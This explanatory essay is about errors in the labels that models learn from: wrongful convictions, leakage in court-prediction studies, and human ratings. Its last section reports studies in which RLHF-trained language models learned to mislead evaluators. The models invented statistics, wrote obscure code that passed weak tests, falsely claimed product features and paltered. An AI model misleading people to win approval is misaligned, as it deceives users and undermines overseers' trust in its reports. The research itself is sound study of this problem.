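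In a larger review that is still under way, staff of the Virginia State Crime Commission have gone through all 7,545 of Burton's known case files, Arrington (2026) reports in *Mary Jane Burton*. They have confirmed 1,280 convictions but still need to find out what happened to 2,848 named suspects. In September 2026, the commission appointed a panel to examine more than 300 cases, according to WMRA's *Virginia State Crime Commission appoints panel to review Mary Jane Burton cases* (2026). These include cases in which someone is still in prison, was executed or has been exonerated, and cases in which Burton testified. The next update is due in January 2027.

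If the allegations are true, they weaken the claim that Burton's cases were representative. Roman and colleagues made that claim because Burton kept samples regardless of how a case turned out, and because supervisors remembered assigning cases to analysts more or less at random. Random assignment would make the cases that reached Burton typical, but not the resulting convictions, because she reported her results before the verdict and they could have influenced it.

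Suppose two analysts each receive cases against 90 guilty and 10 innocent suspects, and courts convict everyone the analyst does not clear. A careful analyst clears seven of the innocent suspects, so three of the 93 convictions are wrong, or 3 percent. An analyst who alters results clears only two, so eight of 98 are wrong, or 8 percent. Retesting only the second analyst's cases would overestimate the share of the laboratory's convictions that are wrong, even though both analysts started with the same mix of suspects.

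The effect on the Virginia estimate depends on how many convictions Burton's errors caused. If seven of the 29 men would have gone free with accurate laboratory work, removing them leaves 22 wrongful convictions out of 224, or 9.8 percent. Seven is only an illustration, and the state review may eventually provide a better number. The original 12.6 percent would still describe the convictions in Burton's files, because courts did convict all 29 men.

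A more basic worry is that Burton might have attached the wrong swabs to some files, an error that a DNA test cannot correct. But the five disputed cases that Jenkins describes involve missing tests, confusing reports and changed results, not swapped samples. Most of the labels were probably right, because in the 2012 results the DNA pointed to the convicted man in 187 of the 227 sexual-assault convictions where testing gave an answer. That would be very unlikely if the samples had been thoroughly mixed up.

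### Guilty pleas without a drug

Drug convictions are easier to check, because a laboratory can test whether the substance was illegal. Michael McKelvey's false conviction was discovered because Houston's laboratories kept testing samples after defendants had pleaded guilty. BBC's *Why Harris County, Texas, leads the US in exonerations* explains that an overworked laboratory gave these samples the lowest priority but still tested them eventually, sometimes years after the defendant had served the sentence.

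In 2014, a reporter asked Inger Chandler, the prosecutor who had recently taken over the county's conviction review section, why courts kept reversing drug convictions. Chandler found a backlog of results that nobody was handling consistently. She arranged for the laboratory to test samples in the order they arrived and sped up notices to public defenders when a sample contained no illegal drug.

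That year, the prosecutor's office audited drug cases since 2004. ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty before lab tests showed roadside drug* reports that in 298 of them, the defendant had pleaded guilty before a laboratory found no drugs in the sample. Calculating the share of pleas that were wrong also requires the total number of guilty pleas whose samples laboratories tested. The 298 cases would be about 3 percent of 10,000 such pleas, or about 0.3 percent of 100,000.

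The audit shows that a guilty plea is weaker evidence than it might seem. L.J. Scott, the chemist who developed the county's field test, argued that an innocent person would probably not plead guilty, while a dealer would be glad of a deal. But many of the 298 could not afford bail and pleaded guilty to get out sooner. Natalie Schultz, a Houston defence lawyer, told the BBC that four homeless clients who said they were innocent took short jail terms even after she said she could not advise it. Chandler thinks most of the defendants had bought fake drugs that they believed were real, in which case their pleas were sincere but wrong.

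The National Registry of Exonerations' *Exonerations in 2016* reports that a field test led to the arrest in 94 of Harris County's 140 drug exonerations, but in the other 46, officers had mistaken an innocent powder, cigarette or pill for a drug.

African Americans made up 71 percent of the people exonerated in the county in 2016 after pleading guilty to drug charges, but 20 percent of the population. Without the number of convictions in each group, these figures don't show whether Black defendants' convictions were more often wrong or just more common. Either way, a model trained on the original pleas would have learned from many false "guilty" labels for Black defendants.

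Since February 2015, Harris County prosecutors have waited for the laboratory to test the sample before offering a plea deal in a felony drug case, unless the deal involves no further time in custody. This exception leaves some risk of wrongful convictions, because the chance to go home immediately can tempt innocent people who cannot afford bail to plead guilty.

After reading about Houston, prosecutors in Multnomah County, Oregon, checked all their guilty pleas for drug possession since 2010. In five cases, the defendant had received probation but the laboratory later detected no controlled substance. All five defendants were exonerated in 2016. Multnomah County went further than Harris County and now requires both a request for laboratory testing and the resulting report in every drug prosecution.

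In 2016, the National Registry of Exonerations knew of no other prosecutors who systematically tested drugs after a guilty plea and dismissed convictions when the results didn't support them. Chandler noted that some places destroy the evidence as soon as the defendant pleads guilty. Even a perfect testing program would miss someone who pleaded guilty to possessing real drugs that belonged to another person, and laboratory tests can't check most convictions for trespassing or resisting arrest.

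### Estimating errors without retesting

Because retesting covers so few crimes, researchers have also tried to estimate the number of wrongful convictions from other records. The lowest well-known estimate is 0.027 percent, which Justice Antonin Scalia cited in a 2006 Supreme Court opinion. Roman and colleagues explain that it comes from taking 340 known wrongful convictions, multiplying by ten to allow for undiscovered ones, and dividing by all felony convictions in the same period. Nearly all the known cases were murders or sexual assaults, while the total included every kind of felony. The multiplier is a guess, and it could easily be far too small for crimes that nobody reinvestigates.

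Later researchers have used more careful methods. Gross, O'Brien, Hu and Kennedy (2014) studied exonerations from death row, Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway (2019) asked prisoners directly, and Spencer (2007) compared the opinions of judges and juries. Kanaya and Taylor, in *Type I and Type II Error Probabilities in the Courtroom*, used defendants' later offending. The results can't be compared directly because the studies cover different crimes and some measure different things.

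| Method | Crimes covered | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA retesting (Walsh and colleagues) | Virginia convictions involving sexual assault, 1973–1987 | 11.6% | Error share |
| Death-row exonerations (Gross and colleagues) | US death sentences, 1973–2004 | 4.1% | Error share |
| Prisoners' own reports (Loeffler and colleagues) | Crimes of people entering Pennsylvania state prisons | 6% | Error share |
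| Judge–jury agreement (Spencer) | Felony jury trials in four US courts, without the death penalty | 13% | Wrong convictions and acquittals, as a share of all verdicts |
| Later offending (Kanaya and Taylor) | Virginia cases less serious than felonies, decided by judges | 16–28% | False-acceptance rate |

The death-row estimate relies on the unusual scrutiny that death sentences attract. Lawyers and courts keep re-examining a case while execution is possible, so they find more of the mistakes than they would in other cases. But many death-row prisoners are resentenced to life, and their cases then lose much of this scrutiny. Dividing exonerations by death sentences would treat those cases as if the scrutiny had continued.

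Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, a method from medicine for estimating risks when some patients leave a study early. At each point in time, the calculation includes only prisoners still under threat of execution. Suppose that 1,000 people receive death sentences and courts exonerate 10 in the first decade. Then 500 move to life sentences, and courts exonerate 10 of the remaining 490 in the second decade. A simple count gives 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. Survival analysis combines a 1 percent chance in the first decade with a 2 percent chance in the second, for a total of about 3 percent.

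The 4.1 percent estimate assumes that prisoners who left death row would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed. If courts tend to reduce a sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, a larger share of those who left may have been innocent, and the estimate is too low. It is also too low if some innocent people on death row never prove their innocence. Kanaya and Taylor note that the original researchers regarded 4.1 percent as probably a lower bound. The result is hard to extend to other crimes, because courts may take more care when someone's life is at stake, while police may be under more pressure to solve a murder.

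Asking prisoners whether they committed the crime covers many more offenses, including those that leave no physical evidence. However, guilty people may lie, even in an anonymous survey. The estimates also vary widely. Walsh and colleagues cite an earlier one from prisoners' reports, by Poveda (2001), of 37.7 percent. The Harris County cases show that the method can also miss wrongful convictions, because someone who bought fake cocaine and thought it was real would tell the researchers that the conviction was correct.

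Spencer's method is close to Cournot's calculation with three judges. If a judge and a jury are each right with probability v, and err independently, they agree with probability u = v² + (1 − v)², which gives

v = 1/2 + 1/2 √(2u − 1).

In Spencer's trials, judges and juries agreed 77 percent of the time, which implies that each was right about 87 percent of the time if their errors were independent. But Kanaya and Taylor point out that a complicated case is likely to be harder for both. A judge and jury also see the same witnesses, so the true accuracy is probably lower, for the reason Cournot gave about shared errors. The calculation also can't separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals without further assumptions.

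Kanaya and Taylor don't need two opinions on each case. They reason that a defendant who commits many similar crimes later was probably guilty this time, but that a judge cannot be influenced by crimes that have not happened yet. Among otherwise similar defendants, the chance of guilt should therefore vary with later offending, while the rates at which judges convict the guilty and the innocent should not. The conviction rate then rises linearly with the chance of guilt, as it does under uniform error.

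If all the defendants with the most later offending are guilty, that group's conviction rate equals a, the conviction rate for guilty defendants. If all those with the least later offending were innocent, their conviction rate would equal b, the false-acceptance rate. The data support the first assumption but not the second, because a guilty person may not offend again.

To estimate b anyway, the researchers assume that half the defendants are guilty at the point where the conviction rate rises most steeply with later offending. The conviction rate there must then be halfway between a and b. If it were 52 percent and a were 82 percent, b would be 22 percent. Many common statistical distributions have this symmetry, but no one can tell from the verdicts whether guilt does.

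The resulting estimate of 16 to 28 percent is a false-acceptance rate, meaning the share of innocent defendants who are convicted. The share of convictions that are wrong could be much lower if most defendants are guilty.

Kanaya and Taylor also estimate that judges are more likely to convict innocent Black defendants than innocent white ones, and more likely to acquit guilty Black defendants than guilty white ones. They show that this could happen if police arrest Black people on weaker evidence and judges then convict them on weaker evidence. But researchers usually learn about later offending from later arrests and court cases, which partly reflect how closely the police watch someone, as in the neighborhood example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. Estimates of the truth that rely on these records can have the same bias.

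## Models trained on court outcomes

Researchers have trained many models on real court rulings, but most of these models were given text that already contained the outcome. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) describes a review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of the papers, or 7 percent, did so. In many of the others, a model "predicted" the verdict from the text of a final judgment that included it.

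Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, meaning that a model receives information nobody would have when they needed the prediction. Kapoor and colleagues add that accuracy was much lower in the few papers that avoided it. A high score on past judgments may therefore show only that a model has learned to recognize phrases like "the claim is dismissed".

### Facts written after the verdict

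Deleting the verdict and legal reasoning and training only on the judgment's statement of facts helps less than it seems to, because a judge writes that statement after hearing both sides and usually knows the result by then. Suppose an employee says that a manager shouted abuse, and the manager denies it. If the tribunal believes the employee, the judge will probably record the shouting as fact; if not, the judge may call it an allegation or leave it out.

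This makes the task too easy for someone testing a forecasting tool. It is worse for someone who wants to know what happened, because when a court gets the facts wrong, its statement of facts supports the same wrong conclusion. A judgment against an innocent person may state that the witness recognized the defendant and omit anything that made the identification doubtful, so a model given that text will predict guilt with high confidence.

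Some researchers have instead used documents written before the court ruled. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) did this for the European Court of Human Rights. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance fell, but notes that leakage may not be the whole reason, because early documents can also lack information that properly affected the ruling.

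*ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) used the plaintiffs' claims in American class actions (lawsuits on behalf of a large group of people), which keeps the judge's hindsight out of the model's input. But lawyers write these claims to persuade, so the model gets one side's account of the case instead of the court's.

### What 200 phrases can predict

Early documents are rarely available in bulk, so Watson and colleagues measured how much leakage matters when a model has to learn from published judgments. They used 13,253 judgments from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. The judgments contained 33,158 claims.

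For each claim, the models received a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words. Language models had extracted both from the judgment, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summary. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, labeled 32,030 claims for training as a win, a loss or "other". A human expert read the full judgments to label the remaining 1,128 claims, which formed the test set.

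These labels do not always record what the tribunal thought of a claim. Under the expert's instructions, a claim counted as a loss if the employee withdrew it or the two sides settled, even though a settlement may have paid the employee. A claim could count as a win because the employer never responded. Even a perfect forecast of these labels would therefore be a poor guide to which employees had been treated unlawfully.

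The researchers scored models by macro-F1. For each outcome, let P be the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are right, and R the share of claims with that outcome that the model finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the three outcomes, so a model cannot do well by ignoring the rare ones. A perfect score is 100.

The best model used a vocabulary of 5,000 three-word phrases and gave each phrase a weight for each outcome. DeepSeek flagged 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". The researchers then tested the model with and without those phrases.

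| Model or reader | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with all phrases | 62.3 |
| Trained with all phrases, tested without the 200 | 60.9 |
| Retrained without the 200 | 61.6 |
| Trained on the 200 alone | 56.1 |
| Legal experts reading the same text | about 51 |

The 200 phrases alone are enough to reach most of the full model's score, but removing them and retraining the model lowers the score by less than a point, because other phrases carry much of the same information. Watson and colleagues are partly right to take this as good news for the field, since useful signal remains after the cleaning. But the other 4,800 phrases also come from text written after the decision, and deleting "claimant failed to" does not restore evidence that the judge chose not to mention. The score of 61.6 is probably still higher than a model could reach before a hearing.

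The list of 200 is also rough. A law professor and a law PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, 20 of which DeepSeek had flagged. They agreed with each other on 73 percent. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67 percent and with the professor on 53 percent, while labelling every phrase a leak would have matched DeepSeek on 67 percent. One flagged phrase that strongly predicted a win, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of an ordinary wages claim. The model may have learned only that such claims often succeed, which a lawyer would know before the hearing.

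In a separate check that did not depend on this list, two legal experts marked the test claims whose text seemed to reveal the outcome. Of the 1,128 claims, 289 were marked by at least one expert. Nearly all the standard models did better on these claims than on the rest.

The same two experts, PhD students who specialized in employment law, provided the human score in the table. They read the same leaky summaries as the models but scored lower than predictions based on the 200 phrases alone. Perhaps they didn't know how often each kind of claim succeeds, which a model can learn from 32,030 examples. DeepSeek's own predictions fit that explanation, since its score rose from 47 with no examples to 54 with five.

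### Choosing which court to believe

Even without leakage, a developer has to decide whose ruling counts as the answer. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) studies this choice at the European Court of Human Rights, where a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases. A few go on to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which can reach a different result. Steging and Zbiegień set out to predict the Grand Chamber's rulings, which made every Chamber ruling an uncertain label because nobody knows what the Grand Chamber would have decided.

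The study trained models on fair-trial cases from before 2015 and tested them on later ones, handling the Chamber cases in nine different ways. One approach accepted the Chamber's rulings as they stood, and another dropped all the Chamber cases. A third gave each Chamber case the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case. Others used the individual judges' votes, for example by recording a violation if at least one judge had voted for it, or by keeping only unanimous cases.

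For one ordinary Chamber case, the models predicted an average 93 percent chance of a violation when a single judge's vote was enough for a violation label in the training data. Models trained only on unanimous cases predicted an average of 2 percent from the same facts. Steging and Zbiegień examined the case and found no clear reason for the difference.

| Chamber cases in training | Correlation with later Chamber rulings | Correlation with later Grand Chamber rulings |
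|---|---|---|
| Accepted as they stood | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Dropped | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Dropped, with extra weight on Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | 0.01 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than chance. Each model seems to have learned something about the court that supplied its labels and nothing about the other court. The evidence is thin, because the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases and results varied a lot between training runs. The models are also so weak that some of the 91-point swing could come from unstable training rather than from the labels.

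Steging and Zbiegień argue that settlements cause the same difficulty, but they did not test this. A dataset without settled cases is unrepresentative, because people do not settle at random. Including them means guessing how a court would have ruled, and the employment tribunal labels show how arbitrary that guess can be.

### Knowing the judge without knowing the case

A model can sometimes predict a ruling without the facts of the case. *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony* (Muhlenbach, Nguyen Phuoc and Sayn, 2020) cites an earlier European Court experiment in which a model given only the judges' surnames was right 65 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models given the text of the cases averaged 75 percent.

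The surnames indicate which country is accused of the violation and roughly when the case was heard, as well as which judges are lenient. The judge from the accused country always sits on the case, and judges serve for limited terms. Some of the 65 percent would therefore remain even if every judge ruled the same way.

American asylum cases are a better test, because courts assign them to judges at random. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) trained models on 602,500 records using only information available when a case opened. The last column shows how often a model scored a randomly chosen successful application higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one.

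| Information given to the model | Correct predictions | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict denial) | 65% | 50% |
| Judge | 71% | 74% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% | 82% |
| Everything known at the start | 82% | 88% |

The paper's abstract reports 80 percent accuracy for predictions from judge and nationality alone, but the detailed results give 76 percent. Nationality also partly reflects the merits of a claim. TRAC, a research organization that compiles US immigration court records, notes that applicants from some countries succeed more often because they are more likely to have the legal grounds that asylum requires.

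The judge's identity also carries information about more than the judge, since it reveals the city. In these data, applicants won 51 percent of cases in New York and 23 percent in Florida. TRAC cautions that a judge's denial rate also reflects the types of cases the judge hears, whether the applicants are detained, and current immigration policy.

An older table holds both nationality and city fixed. TRAC's *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions* covers 24,164 decisions on Chinese applicants by 34 judges in New York. Denial rates ranged from 7.3 percent for the most generous judge to 92.8 percent for the harshest.

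If those two judges received similar cases, their grant rates imply a minimum error rate. Let p be the share of applicants who qualify for asylum. The judge who granted 92.7 percent of cases had an error rate of at least |0.927 − p|, and the judge who granted 7.2 percent had one of at least |p − 0.072|. Whatever p is, these add up to at least 0.855, so the judges' average error rate was at least 42.7 percent. The minimum would be lower if one of them had mostly handled detained applicants or had served in different years. The calculation also doesn't identify which judge was wrong, and it doesn't count mistakes that both made.

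In *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, Chen and Eagel (2017) tried to forecast asylum decisions year by year. They used 492,903 hearings between 1981 and 2013, and trained each year's model only on earlier years. Accuracy reached 82 percent by 2013. But one of the most important features was the judge's average grant rate, which they had calculated using decisions the judge had not yet made. So there was leakage here too, even though the dataset contained no judgment text.

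Without such features, accuracy averaged 79 percent. That is not really a drop, because the original model's counts of right and wrong predictions give an accuracy of 78 percent over the whole period. Always predicting denial would have scored 75 percent, only slightly less than either model, but it would have found none of the successful applicants. The original model found 76 percent of them.

In the cleaned version, the judge's previous five decisions carried 9 percent of the model's total feature weight, and the applicant's nationality carried 10 percent. An applicant's chances may therefore have depended on the judge's recent habits, although a run of similar cases could produce the same pattern.

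Muhlenbach and colleagues found something similar in French divorce rulings from 2013. The location of the court was the most important feature for predicting whether a spouse would receive alimony, with a score of 107 against 34 for the next feature. Their measure tends to give higher scores to features with many possible values, such as court location, so it may exaggerate the difference.

They then removed the court's location, reasoning that the law should be the same throughout France. They reported 99.89 percent accuracy and concluded that the model did not need to know the court. Judges themselves find this decision difficult, so such high accuracy is more likely the result of leakage or of testing on the training data. In more than half of the usable cases the spouses had already agreed on a sum, and judges approved more than 99 percent of those agreements.

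### Simple rules for bail magistrates

These models pooled decisions from many judges. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a separate model for each of 21 bail magistrates in Harris County, Texas, using 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025. In each case, the magistrate could release the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, or set a cash amount. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of cases.

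The researchers looked for small decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age or previous warrants. For each magistrate, they collected all the trees that matched the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one. They set aside the cases where none of those trees matched the decision, about 18 percent of the total, and fitted a final tree to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the final tree matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions.

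This overstates how mechanical the magistrates are, because the researchers had already removed the decisions that simple rules could not explain. Before they did so, the best tree for the median magistrate matched 78 percent of decisions.

Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 of the removed cases, which they describe as noise. Some contained form errors, such as two boxes ticked where only one could apply, but others involved facts missing from the database. In one, the defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. The magistrate was responding to the facts of the case, as a judge should. Dropping such decisions leaves a sample in which individual facts matter less.

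The magistrates seem to follow different rules. The models for two of them gave different answers in 94 percent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. Among cases matched for similarity, decisions by the same magistrate agreed 76 percent of the time, while decisions by different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time.

The researchers describe 55 percent as close to random guessing, but the agreement expected by chance depends on how often each magistrate refuses defendants. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5 percent of defendants at random would agree 71 percent of the time. Agreement of 55 percent therefore suggests that some magistrates refused far more often than others, or that the matched cases were more evenly split than the full dataset.

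### The few cases with a later answer

All of these studies judge a model by how well its predictions match rulings. The employment data do not show whether an employer really discriminated, and the asylum data do not show what happened to applicants after they were sent home. The studies therefore provide good evidence that models learn about the decision-maker, but very little evidence of how far their predictions depart from the facts.

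Bail is a partial exception because a magistrate is trying to predict whether a defendant will return to court, which can be observed later if the defendant is released. Manchanda and colleagues had no such data for Harris County, but they describe a 2018 study of New York City bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Its models predicted failure to appear better than the judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using the models could have reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime, or crime by up to 24.7 percent without increasing jailing.

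If those estimates are roughly right, judges were jailing many people who were safe to release and releasing others who were not. A model trained to imitate the judges would have learned to make the same mistakes.

The independent evidence is incomplete, however. Steging and Zbiegień note that bail outcomes are selective labels, because they exist only for defendants whom a judge released. These outcomes also record whether a defendant returned to court, not whether the defendant committed a crime. The Virginia DNA retesting did establish this for some convictions, but it included no acquittals for comparison.

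### When the ruling is what people want to know

Many people who build these models would reply that they are trying to predict decisions, not discover the truth. A divorcing couple wants to know what a judge is likely to award so they can plan or settle. Asylum clinics have more potential clients than they can help, and Dunn and colleagues suggest that a forecast could help them choose whom to take on. They also propose advising applicants on which court offers the best odds. A model that left out the judge's name would be less useful to all these users, as it would be to the defence lawyer weighing a plea offer.

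This is a good defence of the forecast, but its use can still cause harm. If a clinic picks the clients who are most likely to win, it will turn away people with strong claims who are assigned a harsh judge. TRAC lists legal representation among the factors that appear to affect asylum decisions, so those people would be even more likely to lose. Their losses would enter the next training set and make the forecast look correct. A clinic that wanted to do the most good might instead use the forecast to send its best lawyers to the harshest judges.

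COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, reviewed JURI SAYS, an online system that forecasts European Court rulings. It also warns that lawyers who rely on such predictions may base their strategy on something other than the legal merits. Muhlenbach and colleagues note that French law goes further and prohibits profiling judges.

Kapoor and colleagues would accept a well-tested prediction system that points out likely weaknesses in a lawyer's brief, because the lawyer can ignore it. They oppose using such a system to make decisions or to give a judge a final recommendation. That seems right, since a judge who follows a forecast of what judges usually do adds no new evidence about the case.

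Someone who wants to estimate the merits should at least remove the judge's name from the model's inputs. Where courts assign cases at random, the name has no connection to whether a claim is true, so by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result, including it cannot improve predictions of the truth and will usually make them worse. Without the name, the model predicts roughly what an average judge would decide. This removes the difference between a judge who denies 7 percent of applicants and one who denies 93 percent, but if most judges distrust applicants who tell their stories nervously, the model's predictions will still reflect that distrust.

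## Models trained on human ratings

In RLHF, the model being trained writes the answers that raters judge next, so training can produce more and more answers that exploit the raters' weaknesses. Studies that test raters without training a model on their ratings, such as one that found that an assertive tone hides factual mistakes, may therefore understate the problem.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after the model was trained, and counted how many wrong answers people accepted.

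### More approval without more accuracy

One of the two tasks was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and two answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The other was to write a Python program that solved a given problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

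For the reading task, the researchers trained models with two reward models. One predicted people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other predicted the general preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule predicted people's judgments better than correctness did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.49).

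The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether the model had produced a response before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
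|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in overall approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The paper reports that the false-acceptance rate rose by 24.1% and 18.3%, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60 percent more wrong answers than before. In one of the reading experiments, they made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

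Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. A few gullible people weren't responsible either, because error rates rose for at least 71 percent of the evaluators in every experiment.

Before training, the reading model often argued for both answers at once or quoted irrelevant text. Afterward, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In a question about academic publishing, it made up economic figures, and an evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the dataset's tests,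 while the untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58 percent of them.

When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was responsible.

### The passages that nobody saw

The reading results have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that, during training, the model saw only about the first tenth of a typical passage. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it classified 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the passage and scored each argument using only the question,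 the two possible answers and the argument itself.

Under the acceptance formula given earlier, a model that can't find out which answer is true can't make its answer more likely to be true, so it can raise its reward only by changing how it presents that answer. In the critics' rerun of the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question, and wrote an argument for it.

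Chandna and colleagues then corrected the version with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to 50 percent.

This shows that ordinary RLHF can make a model much more truthful when the facts are available. The cause of the original failure is less clear. The critics attribute it entirely to the missing text, but their own results cast doubt on this. They defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and this did not happen when they removed the text again and kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance instead. A model could still mislead people without meeting that definition, if its accuracy stayed at 50 percent while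 its arguments became more convincing. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so they can't say whether this happened.

The critics also did not rerun either the experiment with the task-specific reward model or the one on programming. Training had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But in the version of the critique posted in December 2025, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

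In a reply included in the same version, Wen and colleagues say that common training software shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They stand by the claim that their models learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

The critics have the stronger case that this setup was not standard. A rater can still look up a quotation in three minutes, and earlier studies with a similar design gave judges help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The original paper also did not mention that the passages were missing, so readers could not evaluate that choice.

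Still, nobody disputes the measurements of human error. The evaluators had the full passage, and they accepted far more wrong answers from the model after it was trained. The reading experiments are therefore good evidence that a model trained against a judge who cannot check the facts will also mislead people who have only a short time to check them. They provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. The programming result is somewhat stronger, because the reward there came from a real, though weak, test of the program.

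The critics accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this incentive has already affected commercial products trained on user feedback, which they distinguish from paid raters' judgments.

### When the model has the facts and the customer doesn't

A shopping experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of the missing passages, because the model was given the relevant facts. The paper's title borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true.

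In a simulated shop, a customer wants a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks an AI assistant about three products. Only the assistant has a table of the products' features. The researchers varied whether the table listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or gave no information. They recorded how often the assistant said that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction.

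| What the assistant's table showed | Assistant claimed the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If half the products had the feature, 12 percent of the assistant's claims that a product had it would be false before training, and 41 percent would be false after. Meanwhile, satisfaction went up, and more than 80 percent of the trained assistant's responses received the highest rating.

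Liang and colleagues also tried to find out whether the assistant had lost track of the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probability it gave to each option as a measure of its beliefs. They then calculated

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 during training. The researchers conclude that the assistant still mostly represented the facts correctly but was less likely to report them. If so, the assistant had moved toward the human simulator from the diamond example, which gives the answer a person would accept. But the probability of a multiple-choice answer is a crude measure of what a model represents, so the figures for false claims are stronger evidence than the index.

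Training also made the assistant more likely to palter, which means to mislead with statements that are literally true. For example, it might praise a fund's past returns and leave out its risks. An audit that looked only for false sentences would miss this. After training, paltering harmed customers' purchases more than any other misleading habit the researchers measured, including unsupported claims.

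The shop is close to a worst case because the customer can't see the feature and gives a rating before finding out. A language model played the customers and raters during training, and the assistants were small models from 2023 and 2024. When the researchers tested the same trained models on questions for 100 other kinds of AI assistant, misleading language still increased, but only by a seventh to a third as much as in the shop.

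### Ratings given after the purchase

The trained models came from an earlier project by the same group, which tested a possible remedy. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the observation that a customer who rates advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and let U(s) be how good the purchase is in that state. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

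immediate rating = Σ b(s | what the assistant said) U(s)

later rating = Σ P(s) U(s),

where b is what the customer believes after the conversation and P is the probability based on the facts. Suppose that the right television is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one is worth −1. A false claim that leaves the customer 95 percent sure of getting 8K earns an immediate rating of 0.9. If the product lacks 8K, the later rating is −1.

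Making people wait months to rate a conversation would be impractical, so the researchers had a language model simulate the purchase and its result, then showed the result to the simulated rater before asking for a rating. They trained one assistant on 10,000 of these comparisons and another on 10,000 immediate comparisons, then tested both with 200 real people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
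|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the facts (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
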